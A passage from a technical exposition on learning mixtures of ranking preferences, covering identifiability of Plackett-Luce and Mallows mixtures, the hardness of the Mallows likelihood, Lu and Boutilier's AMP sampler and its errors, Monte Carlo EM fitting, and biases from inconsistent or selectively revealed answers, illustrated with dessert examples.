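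Zhang and colleagues argue that the exceptions are special enough to ignore in practice. That is reasonable when tastes vary freely over all the items, but less convincing for a survey of one new product and several that customers can't tell apart, where actual preferences may be close to the exceptional case.

### Questions that identify two types

Zhao and Xia also proved that richer answers identify two Plackett-Luce types strictly, with unknown mixing proportions and at least four items. Any of these four formats is enough:

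- each person's top three items in order
- top-two lists together with comparisons of every pair
- the favourite from every set of two, three and four items
- full rankings of every set of four items

In each format, every answer can come from a different person. The third format works because the choices can be combined to recover the share of people with each top two. If the menu is pie, brownie, cheesecake and doughnut, removing the pie changes only the choices of people who would have chosen it. The share of people who rank the pie first and the brownie second is therefore the brownie's share of choices from the three-item menu minus its share from the four-item menu.

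Chierichetti and colleagues proved that sets of two and three items strictly identify two types if the types are known to be equally common. This can fail when the types are not equally common, as their next example shows. In that example, all other desserts have score 1.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pie's score for two thirds of people | 4/9 | 4 |
| Pie's score for one third of people | 64 | 0 |
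| Share choosing the pie from two desserts | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Share choosing the pie from three | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Share choosing the pie from four | 40.4% | 38.1% |

The score of zero keeps the arithmetic simple, and Chierichetti and colleagues note that a similar example works with positive scores. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, showed that such failures are rare when types of any known sizes choose from sets of every size. They can occur only where a certain polynomial in the scores equals zero, which is a set of measure zero. Tang also conjectured, from numerical experiments, that there are no exceptions with four items. The third format in Zhao and Xia's theorem, published a year earlier, covers that case.

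The choice of sets matters as well as their size. If people care about only two of the m items, only a set containing both can show whether the same people like both. Chierichetti and colleagues proved that a survey using small sets therefore needs a number of sets proportional to m² if researchers choose them all in advance. If they can choose each set after seeing earlier results, a number proportional to m is enough.

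### Several answers from one person

Rankings of three items may still not reveal which tastes go together. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) gives an example with four items, here the pie (A), brownie (B), cheesecake (C) and doughnut (D). In one population, half the people rank them ABCD and the other half BADC. In a second, half rank them ABDC and the other half BACD. Any ranking of two or three desserts is equally common in both populations. For instance, half of each population ranks A, B and C in the order ABC, and the other half in the order BAC.

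Two pairwise answers from each person are enough to tell these populations apart. Everyone who prefers the pie to the brownie also prefers the cheesecake to the doughnut in the first population, but prefers the doughnut to the cheesecake in the second. The two answers together involve all four desserts, so they can reveal this connection, which no ranking of three desserts can show.

Covariance measures this connection. Count a choice of the first item in a question as +1 and the second as −1. If a person's answers are independent once their type is fixed, then

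covariance of two answers = covariance, across types, of the types' average answers.

Random errors cancel out, leaving only lasting differences. In the example above, the covariance between the two questions is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

Covariances can also recover the two equally common, opposite dessert types. Their average answers are ±1/3 for pie against brownie, ±0.6 for pie against cheesecake and ±1/3 for brownie against cheesecake. Each covariance is the product of two of these numbers:

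| Two questions answered by the same person | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Pie or brownie; pie or cheesecake | 0.200 |
| Pie or brownie; brownie or cheesecake | 0.111 |
| Pie or cheesecake; brownie or cheesecake | 0.200 |

Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.111, the square of 1/3. So one type must choose the pie over the brownie two-thirds of the time, and the other type must do so one-third of the time. The same calculation gives the remaining probabilities, and the signs of the covariances show which tastes belong to the same type.

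This calculation assumes that the types are equally common. Without that assumption or a formula such as Bradley-Terry, two answers per person are not enough. Rabani, Schulman and Swamy (2012) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* that if we assume nothing about the types, learning K types requires groups of at least 2K − 1 observations, with each group coming from a single type. That means at least three answers per person for two types and five for three.

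The simplest case is when everyone chooses between the same two options, A and B, d times. K types have K choice probabilities and K − 1 free mixing proportions, but the answers give only d free numbers, which are the shares of people who choose A once, twice, and so on up to d times. Suppose half the people choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. In a second population, 9/13 of people choose A 30% of the time and 4/13 choose it 95% of the time. In both populations, people choose A half the time overall, and 34% choose it twice in a row. Telling the populations apart takes a third answer, because 26.0% of people in the first choose A three times in a row, compared with 28.3% in the second.

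### What repeats and a "no preference" option settle

Earlier, three very different populations all produced a 50/50 split. Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly what anonymous answers leave open for any split. As before, A counts as +1 and B as −1, and τ is the variance across people's average answers. Let μ be the overall average answer and α the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. Anonymous answers determine μ, but every combination that satisfies

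α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

remains possible. If 70% choose A, then μ = 0.4. The share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 60%, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. Here are four populations that fit.

| Population | Share choosing A when forced | Chance that a person's two forced answers differ | "No preference" answers if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 0% |
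| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% never have a preference | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 70% | 42% | 60% |

Repeated questions cannot distinguish the first population from the last, and a "no preference" option cannot distinguish the last two. Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeated questions determine μ and τ, that the "no preference" option determines μ and α, and that a survey needs both to determine all three.

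These results assume that people without a preference choose either item with equal probability. If they tend to pick whichever item comes first, the share choosing A no longer measures preference. A "no preference" option can also group together people who find the items equally good, can't compare them or don't want to answer.

Knowing τ is also not the same as knowing the types, because many different mixtures have the same variance.

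### How much data, and how much computation?

Identifiability concerns exact probabilities, but real surveys only estimate them, so an identifiable mixture can still be very hard to find. This can happen when a population is near an exceptional set, even if that set has measure zero. Suppose the opposite dessert types make up 51% and 49% of the population instead of half each. The pie then beats the cheesecake 50.6% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split four times out of five, at the usual 5% level, would take more than 54,000 answers about that pair, and those answers would not yet determine any scores.

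Richer questions don't remove the problem. Distinguishing the four-dessert example's 40.4% from 38.1% takes about 3,400 people. With repeated questions, distinguishing 28.3% from 26.0% takes about 3,000 people who each answer three times.

Saravanan and colleagues calculated how many answers a survey needs to guarantee that it correctly classifies τ and α as above or below chosen thresholds. For one question, with both values at least 0.1 from their thresholds and 95% confidence, their formulas require about 61,000 anonymous answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with a "no preference" option. The last number is much smaller because the survey observes α directly but estimates τ from the difference between two other quantities. These are worst-case guarantees. In their simulations, 512 anonymous answers per question and at most 64 of each of the other kinds were enough to classify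 cases reliably.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that its method recovered the true parameters of simulated mixtures in most settings, but failed when there were many types with highly correlated scores or when noise dominated the answers. Correlated scores are likely in practice, since people with different values still agree on many questions.

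In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simulated rankings from two, three or four types. With three or four types and only pairwise comparisons, the model did no better than guessing at assigning new answers to types, but it recovered the types from longer rankings. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of limit Zhao and Xia describe. However, that limit is about strict identifiability, and the experiment cannot show whether the pairs lacked the information or the training failed to extract it.

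An algorithm can fail to find the types even when the data are good enough to reveal them. Dhawan and colleagues simulated two opposite types with 50 items and 1,000 comparisons, each of which gave a slightly noisy utility gap instead of just a winner. They started the EM algorithm from various mixtures of the true utilities and random ones. When at least half of the starting point came from the true utilities, the algorithm almost always recovered them very accurately. With more randomness, it often ended far from them on the same data.

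## How can full rankings be sampled from a few answers?

In a Mallows mixture, the probability of a person's answers is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings consistent with those answers. There are usually too many of these rankings to go through one by one, so samplers draw a manageable number at random, with probabilities close to those the model gives them once the answers are known.

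### Partitioned preferences

Before Lu and Boutilier's *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences* (2011), methods for Mallows models accepted only restricted forms of data. Murphy and Martin's algorithm (2003) needed full rankings, while Busse and colleagues (2007) could use top-k lists. Lebanon and Mao (2008) could use the most general of these forms, which they called *partitioned preferences*.

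A partitioned preference sorts all m items into groups. The person prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one, and the order within each group is unspecified. A full ranking has m groups of one item each, and a top-k list has k groups of one followed by one group containing the rest. Star ratings also qualify if the person has rated every item. But someone who has rated 12 films out of 200 hasn't given a partitioned preference, because the ratings don't show where the other 188 belong. The single answer "pie over cheesecake" isn't a partitioned preference either if the items also include a brownie, which could come first, second or third.

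Partitioned preferences are convenient because the Mallows model has a formula for them. Call φ^d(r, σ), the numerator of the Mallows formula, the *weight* of a ranking r. The weights of all completions then add up to

φ^δ × Z(size of group 1) × Z(size of group 2) × …,

where δ is the number of pairs from different groups that the person orders against the reference ranking, and Z(g) is the Mallows constant for g items. Suppose the reference ranking is ABC (pie, brownie, cheesecake), φ = 0.5, and a diner prefers the cheesecake to both other desserts. Then δ = 2 and the total is 0.25 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.375. Dividing by Z = 2.625 for three items gives a probability of 0.143, which matches the sum of the earlier table's entries for CAB and CBA. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference with Partial Ranking Queries* (2012) notes that Busse and colleagues and Lebanon and Mao both relied on this kind of shortcut.

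### Why the likelihood is hard to compute

No such formula covers arbitrary sets of comparisons, and a single answer about twenty items leaves about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ weights to add up.

A faster method of adding them up would have to solve a counting problem known to be difficult. Suppose there is one type and φ = 1, so that all m! rankings are equally likely. The probability of the answers is then the number of completions divided by m!. In the earlier example with five items and the answers "A over B" and "C over B", it is 40/120. Multiplying the probability by m! gives the number of completions, so any fast way to compute the probability would also be a fast way to count completions.

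Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting completions is *#P-complete*. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a computer can check any one solution quickly. A fast method for a #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Lu and Boutilier concluded that computing the Mallows likelihood from arbitrary comparisons is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

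This applies to the worst case as m grows. Small problems remain easy, and so do some large ones. For example, if a person's answers settle nearly every pair, few full rankings fit those answers, and a computer can list them all.

### Building a ranking by insertion

Drawing rankings from a Mallows model is simpler when the person has given no answers. Mallows's error-prone judge could do it in that case, but with ten items and φ = 0.5, the judge would have to start over about 280,000 times on average before making a set of comparisons without a cycle.

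*Repeated insertion*, which Doignon and colleagues published in 2004, avoids cycles altogether. It takes the items in the order of the reference ranking and adds them one at a time to a growing list. The i-th item can go into any position j from 1 (the top) to i (the bottom), with probability

φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

With the reference ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, the ranking starts with only the pie. The brownie goes below it with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. The cheesecake then goes to the bottom with probability 4/7, to the middle with probability 2/7 and to the top with probability 1/7. The result is CAB if the brownie goes below the pie and the cheesecake goes to the top, which has probability 2/3 × 1/7, or 0.095. This is the same as the Mallows probability in the earlier table.

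When the i-th item enters at position j, it moves ahead of i − j items that the reference ranking places above it. Each insertion therefore adds i − j to the Kendall tau distance, so the numerators from all the steps multiply to φ^d(r, σ). The denominators multiply to Z regardless of where the items enter. Each ranking arises from exactly one sequence of positions, so its probability is φ^d(r, σ) / Z, as the Mallows model requires.

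The procedure is also fast. Its running time grows with m² in the worst case, but Lu and Boutilier show that it grows only linearly when φ is not too close to 1, because most items are inserted near the bottom. At φ = 0.5, a new item is placed ahead of fewer than one other on average. If each item has its own value of φ, the same procedure samples from a variant of the model in which some reversals count more than others. *MenuNet* (2026) uses repeated insertion to simulate preferences for experiments on matching markets.

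### Adding a person's answers

One way to sample rankings that fit a person's answers is to draw rankings by repeated insertion and discard those that disagree. This works for "A over C" in the dessert example, where 76% of the draws are kept, but it is inefficient when the answers are surprising. If φ = 0.5 and a person puts the top five items of the reference ranking in exactly the opposite order, only about one draw in 9,800 agrees with them. Restarting the judge whenever the comparisons form a cycle is no better. Lu and Boutilier consider a case with φ close to 1 and 120 items, of which a person has compared only 30. The other 90 items can be split into 30 separate triples, each with a one-in-four chance of a cycle, so more than 99.9% of attempts fail.

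Lu and Boutilier instead use the answers during the insertions. Their *generalized repeated insertion model* (GRIM) lets the probabilities of where an item is inserted depend on where earlier items went, unlike ordinary repeated insertion. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over rankings is a product of such conditional probabilities, so GRIM can in principle sample from any of them, including the Mallows model conditioned on a person's answers.

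If the answer is "A over C" and φ is again 0.5, the possible completions are ABC, ACB and BAC, with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by their total of 2 gives the exact probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. B is below A in the first two rankings, so to match these probabilities GRIM must insert B below A with probability 0.75. C then goes to the bottom with probability 2/3 and to the middle with probability 1/3. If B is above A, C can only go to the bottom.

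The difficult step is computing the 0.75. Without any answers, the brownie would go below the pie with probability 2/3. The answer "A over C" doesn't involve the brownie, but it raises this probability to 0.75 because the cheesecake must go below the pie, and it has two possible places there if the brownie is also below the pie but only one if the brownie is above it. To compute the exact probability, GRIM has to account for all the ways of placing the remaining items.

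Lu and Boutilier prove that computing the exact insertion probabilities is also #P-hard, again using φ = 1. All completions are then equally likely, so the product of the insertion probabilities leading to any one of them is 1 divided by the number of completions. For "A over C", the probabilities leading to ABC are 2/3 and 1/2, and their product is 1/3 because there are three completions. An algorithm that computed insertion probabilities quickly could therefore also be used to count completions quickly.

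### AMP: insertion without looking ahead

Lu and Boutilier's practical sampler, AMP (for "approximate Mallows posterior"), leaves out the looking ahead. It keeps the weights of ordinary repeated insertion and rules out the positions that contradict the person's answers:

1. Add all the comparisons that follow from the person's answers by transitivity.
2. Start a list with the first item of the reference ranking.
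3. For the i-th item, find the allowed positions. The highest, lᵢ, is just below the lowest item on the list that the person prefers to the new one, or the top if there is none. The lowest, hᵢ, is just above the highest item on the list that the person likes less, or the bottom if there is none.
4. Insert the item at an allowed position j with probability proportional to φ^(i−j), and go on to the next item.

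Suppose the list so far is B, A, D, C, and the person prefers B to E and E to D. Then E can go second or third, just before or just after A. These positions have weights φ³ and φ², so with φ = 0.5, E goes second with probability 1/3 and third with probability 2/3.

The first step, adding the comparisons implied by transitivity, keeps AMP from getting stuck. For example, the answers "B over C" and "C over A" don't directly compare A with B. Without the implied "B over A", AMP might put A above B and then have nowhere to put C. Lu and Boutilier prove that once the implied comparisons are added, every item always has an allowed position and AMP can reach every full ranking consistent with the answers. One draw takes time proportional to m².

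The probability that AMP produces a completion r is

φ^d(r, σ) / (W₁ × W₂ × … × W_m), where Wᵢ = φ^(i−hᵢ) + … + φ^(i−lᵢ).

Wᵢ is the total weight of the positions open to the i-th item. The numerator is the correct Mallows weight, so AMP's only error comes from the denominator, which can vary between completions but should be the same for all of them.

For "A over C", W₂ is always 1.5, because the brownie can go above or below the pie. W₃ is 1.5 if the brownie went below the pie and 1 if it went above. The denominator is therefore 2.25 for ABC and ACB and 1.5 for BAC, but it should be 2 for all three.

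| Completion of "A over C" | Weight | AMP's denominator | Exact probability | AMP's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 2.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| ACB | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| BAC | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

AMP produces BAC a third more often than it should. Lu, both alone and in the two papers with Boutilier, uses the same evidence to illustrate GRIM but prints AMP's probabilities as if they were the exact ones.

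### When AMP is exact

AMP samples exactly whenever its denominator is the same for all completions. Lu and Boutilier prove that this holds for every partitioned preference, the kind of data that older methods could handle. When AMP inserts an item, the members of its group that are already on the list are next to each other, with the higher groups above them and the lower groups below. The number of open positions is one more than the number of those members, however they are arranged, so Wᵢ doesn't depend on earlier choices.

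AMP is also exact for some preferences that aren't partitioned. For "A over B", the brownie must go below the pie and the cheesecake can then go anywhere, so the denominator is always 1.75. This works because the two compared desserts come first in the reference ranking, so AMP fixes their order before placing anything else. Errors arise when the placement of an early item changes the positions left for a later one.

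### Surprising answers and long lists

AMP does worse when the answer contradicts the reference ranking. Suppose the diner says "C over A" instead, with φ still 0.5.

| Completion of "C over A" | Exact probability | AMP's probability |
|---|---|---|
| CAB | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| BCA | 0.400 | 0.222 |
| CBA | 0.200 | 0.111 |

The two most likely completions, CAB and BCA, each reverse two pairs of the reference ranking. AMP samples CAB more often because it inserts the brownie into the ranking before it inserts the cheesecake. Leaving the brownie below the pie reverses no pairs at that step, but the cheesecake must then go above both, which reverses two.

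A smaller φ makes this much worse. *Supporting Hard Queries over Probabilistic Preferences* (Ping, Stoyanovich and Kimelfeld, 2020) uses the same example with φ = 0.01. CAB and BCA should then each make up just under half of the samples, but AMP produces CAB 99% of the time and BCA 1%.

The error can grow without limit as the number of items increases, even if the answers agree with the reference ranking. In Lu and Boutilier's worst case, φ = 1 and a person has ranked every item except the first one in the reference ranking. The m possible completions, one for each place that item can take, are equally likely. AMP starts with the unranked item and adds the others in order. As long as every item so far has gone above it, the next one goes above or below with equal probability. Once one goes below, all later ones must too. The unranked item therefore ends up first half the time, second a quarter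 of the time, and so on.

In this case, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of AMP's distribution from the exact one is

1 − 1/m + (m − 1)/2 − log₂ m bits.

The table also gives it as a percentage of the exact distribution's *entropy*, which measures how spread out that distribution is and equals log₂ m here.

| Items | Unranked item last, exact | Unranked item last, AMP | Divergence, bits | Share of entropy |
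|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 6.25% | 0.48 | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.08 | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0002% | 6.13 | 142% |

The divergence depends on φ as well as m. With φ = 0.5 and the same answers, it levels off at about 8.5% of the entropy as the number of items grows, because the unranked item rarely belongs far down the list. The divergence also depends on the order of insertion. When φ = 1, any ranking can serve as the reference, and AMP would be exact if it inserted the unranked item last.

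Lu and Boutilier also derived limits on how far AMP's probability for a ranking can be from the true one. These limits require bounds on the total weight of the completions, which is hard to compute. For the upper bound, they treat every undecided pair as if it could go either way independently of the others, which also counts cyclic results. For the lower bound, they count only the completions that keep a largest possible set of uncompared items together in one block. For "A over C", the true total is 2, and the bounds are 1.5 and 2.25. In the worst case with 20 items, the true total is 20 but the upper bound is 524,288, so the guarantee is of little use where AMP performs worst.

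### Correcting the samples

Since AMP's formula gives the probability of every ranking it produces, its errors can be corrected afterwards. One method is *importance sampling*, which weights each sample by its correct probability divided by AMP's. It also estimates the likelihood. Dividing φ^d(r, σ) by AMP's probability for r leaves the denominator of AMP's formula, whose average over many samples approaches the total weight of the completions. For "A over C", the denominator is 2.25 two thirds of the time and 1.5 one third of the time. The average is 2, the correct total, and dividing it by 2.625 gives the probability of the answer, 0.762.

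The average is accurate over many draws but can be far off with only a few. In Ping and colleagues' example, BCA appears in only 1% of draws, but its denominator is about 100 times as large as that of CAB. About four in five batches of twenty draws don't include BCA, and the likelihood estimated from those batches is half of what it should be.

Ping and colleagues fix this by running AMP on several new Mallows models. Each uses as its reference ranking one of the completions closest to the original reference ranking, here CAB and BCA. They then weight the pooled samples to match the original model. Finding the closest completions is intractable in general, so they use a greedy search that inserts each missing item where it adds least to the distance. They built the method to answer questions about databases of uncertain preferences, such as whether any voter prefers a male candidate to a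 female one from the same party. In a test on simulated polls with 20 to 30 candidates, the method's relative error was under 1% in 77% of cases and at most 10% in 93%, but the largest was 63%.

Lu and Boutilier's own correction, MMP, is a *Metropolis* sampler. It keeps a current ranking and repeatedly uses AMP to propose a replacement, which it accepts with probability

min(1, AMP's denominator for the proposal / AMP's denominator for the current ranking).

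MMP tends to reject the rankings that AMP produces too often, because they have small denominators. In the "A over C" example, MMP accepts a proposed move from ABC to BAC two times in three and always accepts the reverse. AMP initially draws BAC with probability 33.3%. One Metropolis step lowers this to 25.9%, and further steps bring it towards the correct 25%.

Lu and Boutilier prove that MMP always converges to the exact distribution, but their proof doesn't establish how long this takes. MMP can accept only rankings that AMP proposes. In the worst case with 20 items, AMP proposes the ranking with the unranked item at the bottom about once in 524,000 draws, so a chain of a few thousand steps would almost certainly never visit it.

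### Sampling without counting

Lu and Boutilier's hardness proofs concern exact probabilities, and a method can sample completions almost perfectly without a fast way to count them. When φ = 1, one method starts from any completion and repeatedly picks two neighbouring items at random. Each time, it either leaves them alone or swaps them if the person's answers allow it. After enough steps, all completions are nearly equally likely.

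Karzanov and Khachiyan proposed a chain of this kind in 1991 and proved that on the order of m⁶ log m steps are enough. *Mixing times of lozenge tiling and card shuffling Markov chains* lowers this bound to order m³ log m and shows that some partial rankings need that many steps. *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016) describes a variant that picks pairs near the middle of the ranking more often and has a bound of the same order.

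Swapping neighbours is slow because an item must cross the ranking one place at a time. Wang (2026), in *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, studied a generalization of the card shuffle that moves a random card to a random place. Wang proved that it needs only about m log m steps for every partial ranking of m items, or about m² log m elementary operations in total. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,200 operations for 20 items, compared with 24,000 for neighbour swaps.

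These guarantees cover AMP's worst case, where φ = 1, but not the Mallows model with smaller φ, in which completions have unequal weights. Samplers for the Bayesian Mallows model must also handle unequal weights. Vitelli and colleagues (2017) make small random changes to a person's current ranking. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* lists every possible order of only the items the person has compared, because its method requires the number of completions as well as samples. This is practical only if each person's answers allow few orders.

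### How accurate is AMP in practice?

Lu and Boutilier tested AMP on simulated people. For each setting, they drew 20 rankings from a Mallows model and revealed each pairwise comparison with probability α. They listed every full ranking consistent with each person's answers, computed the exact distribution, and measured AMP's divergence from it as a share of the entropy.

| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed |
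|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons revealed, α | 0.1 to 0.9 | m = 10, φ = 0.5 |
| Dispersion φ | 0.1 to 1 | m = 10, α = 0.2 |
| Number of items m | 4 to 20 | φ = 0.5; α = 0.2 up to 13 items, 0.5 above |

The average error ranged from 1% to 5% of the entropy across these settings. The very bad case above, with φ = 1 and everything ranked except one particular item, is evidently rare when the revealed pairs are random.

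Errors can be sizeable even when the average is in this range. In the dessert example, AMP produces BAC a third too often when the answer is "A over C", yet the divergence is 1.6% of the entropy. For "C over A", the divergence is 14%. People drawn from that model answer "A over C" 76% of the time, so the average is 4.6%.

The test also favours AMP in two ways. First, each person's answers came from the same model that AMP then used to complete them, so for most values of φ the answers largely agreed with the model's reference ranking. In a mixture, AMP must also complete people's answers under types they don't belong to, where surprising answers like "C over A" are common. Second, Lu and Boutilier had to list every completion, so they kept the problems small. With more than 13 items, they revealed half of all comparisons, and transitivity settles many of the rest. The test therefore provides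 little evidence of how well AMP works for someone who has compared a handful of items out of 200.

MMP would remove the bias given enough steps, but each step requires another draw from AMP. Lu judged AMP accurate enough and much faster, and used it without the correction when fitting mixtures.

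## How are the types learned, and how well does it work?

Fitting a Mallows mixture would be simple if every diner's type and full ranking were known. The mixing proportions would be the shares of diners of each type, and each type's reference ranking and dispersion would come from its own members' rankings. Real surveys supply neither types nor full rankings, so Lu and Boutilier use the EM algorithm, which guesses the missing information from the current parameters, refits the parameters to the guesses, and repeats. Exact EM would average over every possible type and completion of the ranking for each person. Lu and Boutilier average over random draws instead, a method called *Monte Carlo EM*.

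### Drawing a type and a ranking for each person

For each person, the algorithm starts from any ranking that fits their answers and alternates between two draws, a procedure called *Gibbs sampling*:

1. Given the person's current full ranking r, draw type t with probability proportional to πₜ × φₜ^d(r, σₜ) / Zₜ.
2. Given that type, draw a new completion of the person's answers from the type's Mallows model.

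In the earlier example, 30% of diners were type 1 (reference ranking ABC), 70% were type 2 (CBA), and φ was 0.5 for both. Suppose a diner has said only "A over B" and their current ranking is ACB. This ranking disagrees with ABC on one pair and with CBA on two, so the weights are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for type 1 and 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.175 for type 2. The first step therefore assigns the diner to type 1 with probability 0.46. If it assigns them to type 2, the second step draws a ranking near CBA that still has A above B, most often CAB.

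In their experiments, Lu and Boutilier make the second draw with AMP, their fast but approximate sampler, and its errors distort the probabilities of the types. For this diner, the correct probability of type 1 is 46%, but Gibbs sampling with AMP converges to 52%. The estimate is too high because, under type 2, AMP draws ABC a third of the time instead of 14%, and drawing ABC makes type 1 more likely when the type is next drawn.

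Lu and Boutilier's printed formula for the first step leaves out Zₜ. The omission makes no difference if all types have the same dispersion, but otherwise it favours the looser types. With ten items, Z is about ten times as large at φ = 0.74 as at φ = 0.61, so a program that followed the printed formula would overstate the odds of the looser type about tenfold.

### Refitting the types

Once everyone has a set of draws, the algorithm updates three things in turn. A type's new mixing proportion is its share of all the draws. Its new reference ranking should be the *Kemeny ranking* of the rankings drawn for that type, which is the one with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to them. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

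Lu and Boutilier settle for a local search. It starts from the type's previous reference ranking and takes the items in order from second place down. Each item keeps moving up one place as long as most of the drawn rankings put it above the item it would pass. The search needs only a count for each pair of items, so the program doesn't have to store the rankings.

A local search can stop too early if the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 55% of a type's rankings put the pie (A) above the brownie (B), 70% put the brownie above the cheesecake (C), and 65% put the cheesecake above the pie. Starting from ABC, the search makes no swaps, because both neighbouring pairs agree with the majority. But the rankings disagree with ABC on an average of 1.4 pairs, and with BCA on only 1.2. This problem should fade as the types become distinct, because with enough draws from a single Mallows type, the majorities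 agree with its reference ranking and the search finds it.

The dispersion comes last. Lu and Boutilier find it by gradient ascent, which moves φ in small steps towards a higher likelihood. The best φ is the one at which the model's expected distance from the reference ranking equals the average distance in the draws. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give the formula for this expected distance:

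mφ / (1 − φ) − [φ/(1 − φ) + 2φ²/(1 − φ²) + … + mφᵐ/(1 − φᵐ)].

With three desserts and φ = 0.5, it gives 3 − (1 + 0.667 + 0.429), or about 0.905 pairs. So if a type's rankings disagree with its reference ranking on 0.905 pairs on average, the new φ is 0.5. The best reference ranking doesn't depend on φ, so updating the parameters in this order gives the best combination whenever the local search finds the true Kemeny ranking.

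### Starting points, likelihood and running time

EM improves whatever solution it starts from, so it can end at a *local optimum*, where no small change helps but a very different set of types would fit better. Lu and Boutilier choose the starting types by K-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of K central rankings, replaces each centre with the Kemeny ranking of its group, and repeats. They also ran EM 10 times on each sushi data set and 20 times for each number of types on the film data, which they considered more than necessary.

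Comparing different numbers of types requires the likelihood, which is #P-hard to compute exactly. Lu and Boutilier estimate it with the importance sampling described earlier, taking T draws from AMP for each person and type, then averaging the results over types, weighted by the mixing proportions.

The estimate of the likelihood is right on average, but its logarithm tends to be slightly too low. For "A over C" in the dessert example, the true total is 2, which has a logarithm of 0.693, but the logarithm of the estimate from a single draw averages 0.676. More draws reduce the gap. In tests with 50 simulated people and up to nine items, the estimates improved markedly as T rose from 1 to 120 and got slightly worse as the number of items grew.

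Each AMP draw takes time proportional to m², and updating all the reference rankings takes time proportional to Km². Drawing rankings for thousands of people therefore takes most of the time, but several processors can share that work. For about 4,000 people and 200 films, EM took 15 to 20 minutes on a 3 GHz dual-core computer. EM produces only a single best estimate. *Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model* criticises the method for giving no measure of uncertainty, so a user can't tell which types the data support well and which would change with a few more respondents.

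### When people contradict themselves

The method assumes that each person's answers are consistent, which can be far from true. In *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) played 46 listeners pairs of synthesized sounds, derived from the movement of a cellist's bow, and asked which sound in each pair better evoked human movement. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds, and 37 listeners' answers contained a cycle.

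AMP can't complete answers that contain a cycle, and leaving these people out would have cost Crispino and colleagues four fifths of their listeners.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose a diner's true ranking is ABC and they answer each of the three dessert questions wrongly 10% of the time. Their answers will form a cycle with probability 9%, but with probability 18% they will contain mistakes and still form a consistent ranking. The method would treat that ranking as the diner's real taste. Across many diners, these errors would make φ too large, so rankings within each type would look more varied than they are.

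Crispino and colleagues instead allow for mistakes. In one version of their model, every answer has the same chance of being wrong, like the error rate ε described earlier. In the other, mistakes are more likely when the items are similar. They also extend the model to several types.

### When people choose what to compare

The method also assumes that which pairs people reveal doesn't depend on how they rank the items. This is a strict form of the *missing at random* assumption in statistics.

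Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, work out what happens if people instead compare only their two favourite items. In their example, rankings follow a Plackett-Luce model in which three items, here the pie, the brownie and the cheesecake, have scores of 14, 5 and 1.

| Comparison | Share in the whole population | Share among the answers revealed |
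|---|---|---|
| Pie over brownie | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Pie over cheesecake | 93.3% | 76.0% |
| Brownie over cheesecake | 83.3% | 55.9% |

The cheesecake seems much more popular than it is because only people who like it include it in their answers. The three desserts still come out in the right order in this example, but Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues point out that an item can look arbitrarily bad if people mention it only when they rank it last.

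Star ratings introduce the opposite bias. Two films with the same number of stars yield no comparison, so the remaining comparisons tend to be between films far apart in a person's ranking. In the Mallows example with reference ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, 76% of diners prefer the pie to the cheesecake. If each diner revealed only how their favourite compares with their least favourite, 89% of those comparing these two desserts would prefer the pie, and diners of this type would appear to agree more than they do.

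*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service about how they choose which songs to rate. All of them had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study. Of these users, 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about.

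The researchers then asked each user to rate ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for these songs than for the songs users had chosen to rate. A mixture model that also described which ratings were missing predicted the ratings of the randomly chosen songs better than one that assumed ratings were missing at random.

Film ratings from the website MovieLens, which Lu and Boutilier used, are also mostly high. This means that a film's place in a type's reference ranking depends mainly on the members who chose to watch it. If a type includes many people who avoid old films, its ranking of old films reflects the tastes of the few who watch them.

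### Recovering simulated types

Lu and Boutilier first tested their algorithm on simulated people whose types they knew. The standard case had 20 items and three types, with 50 people per type. Each type had a random reference ranking and a dispersion between 0.2 and 0.8, and each person revealed 20% of their comparisons. They varied one of these settings at a time and averaged 20 runs for each value.

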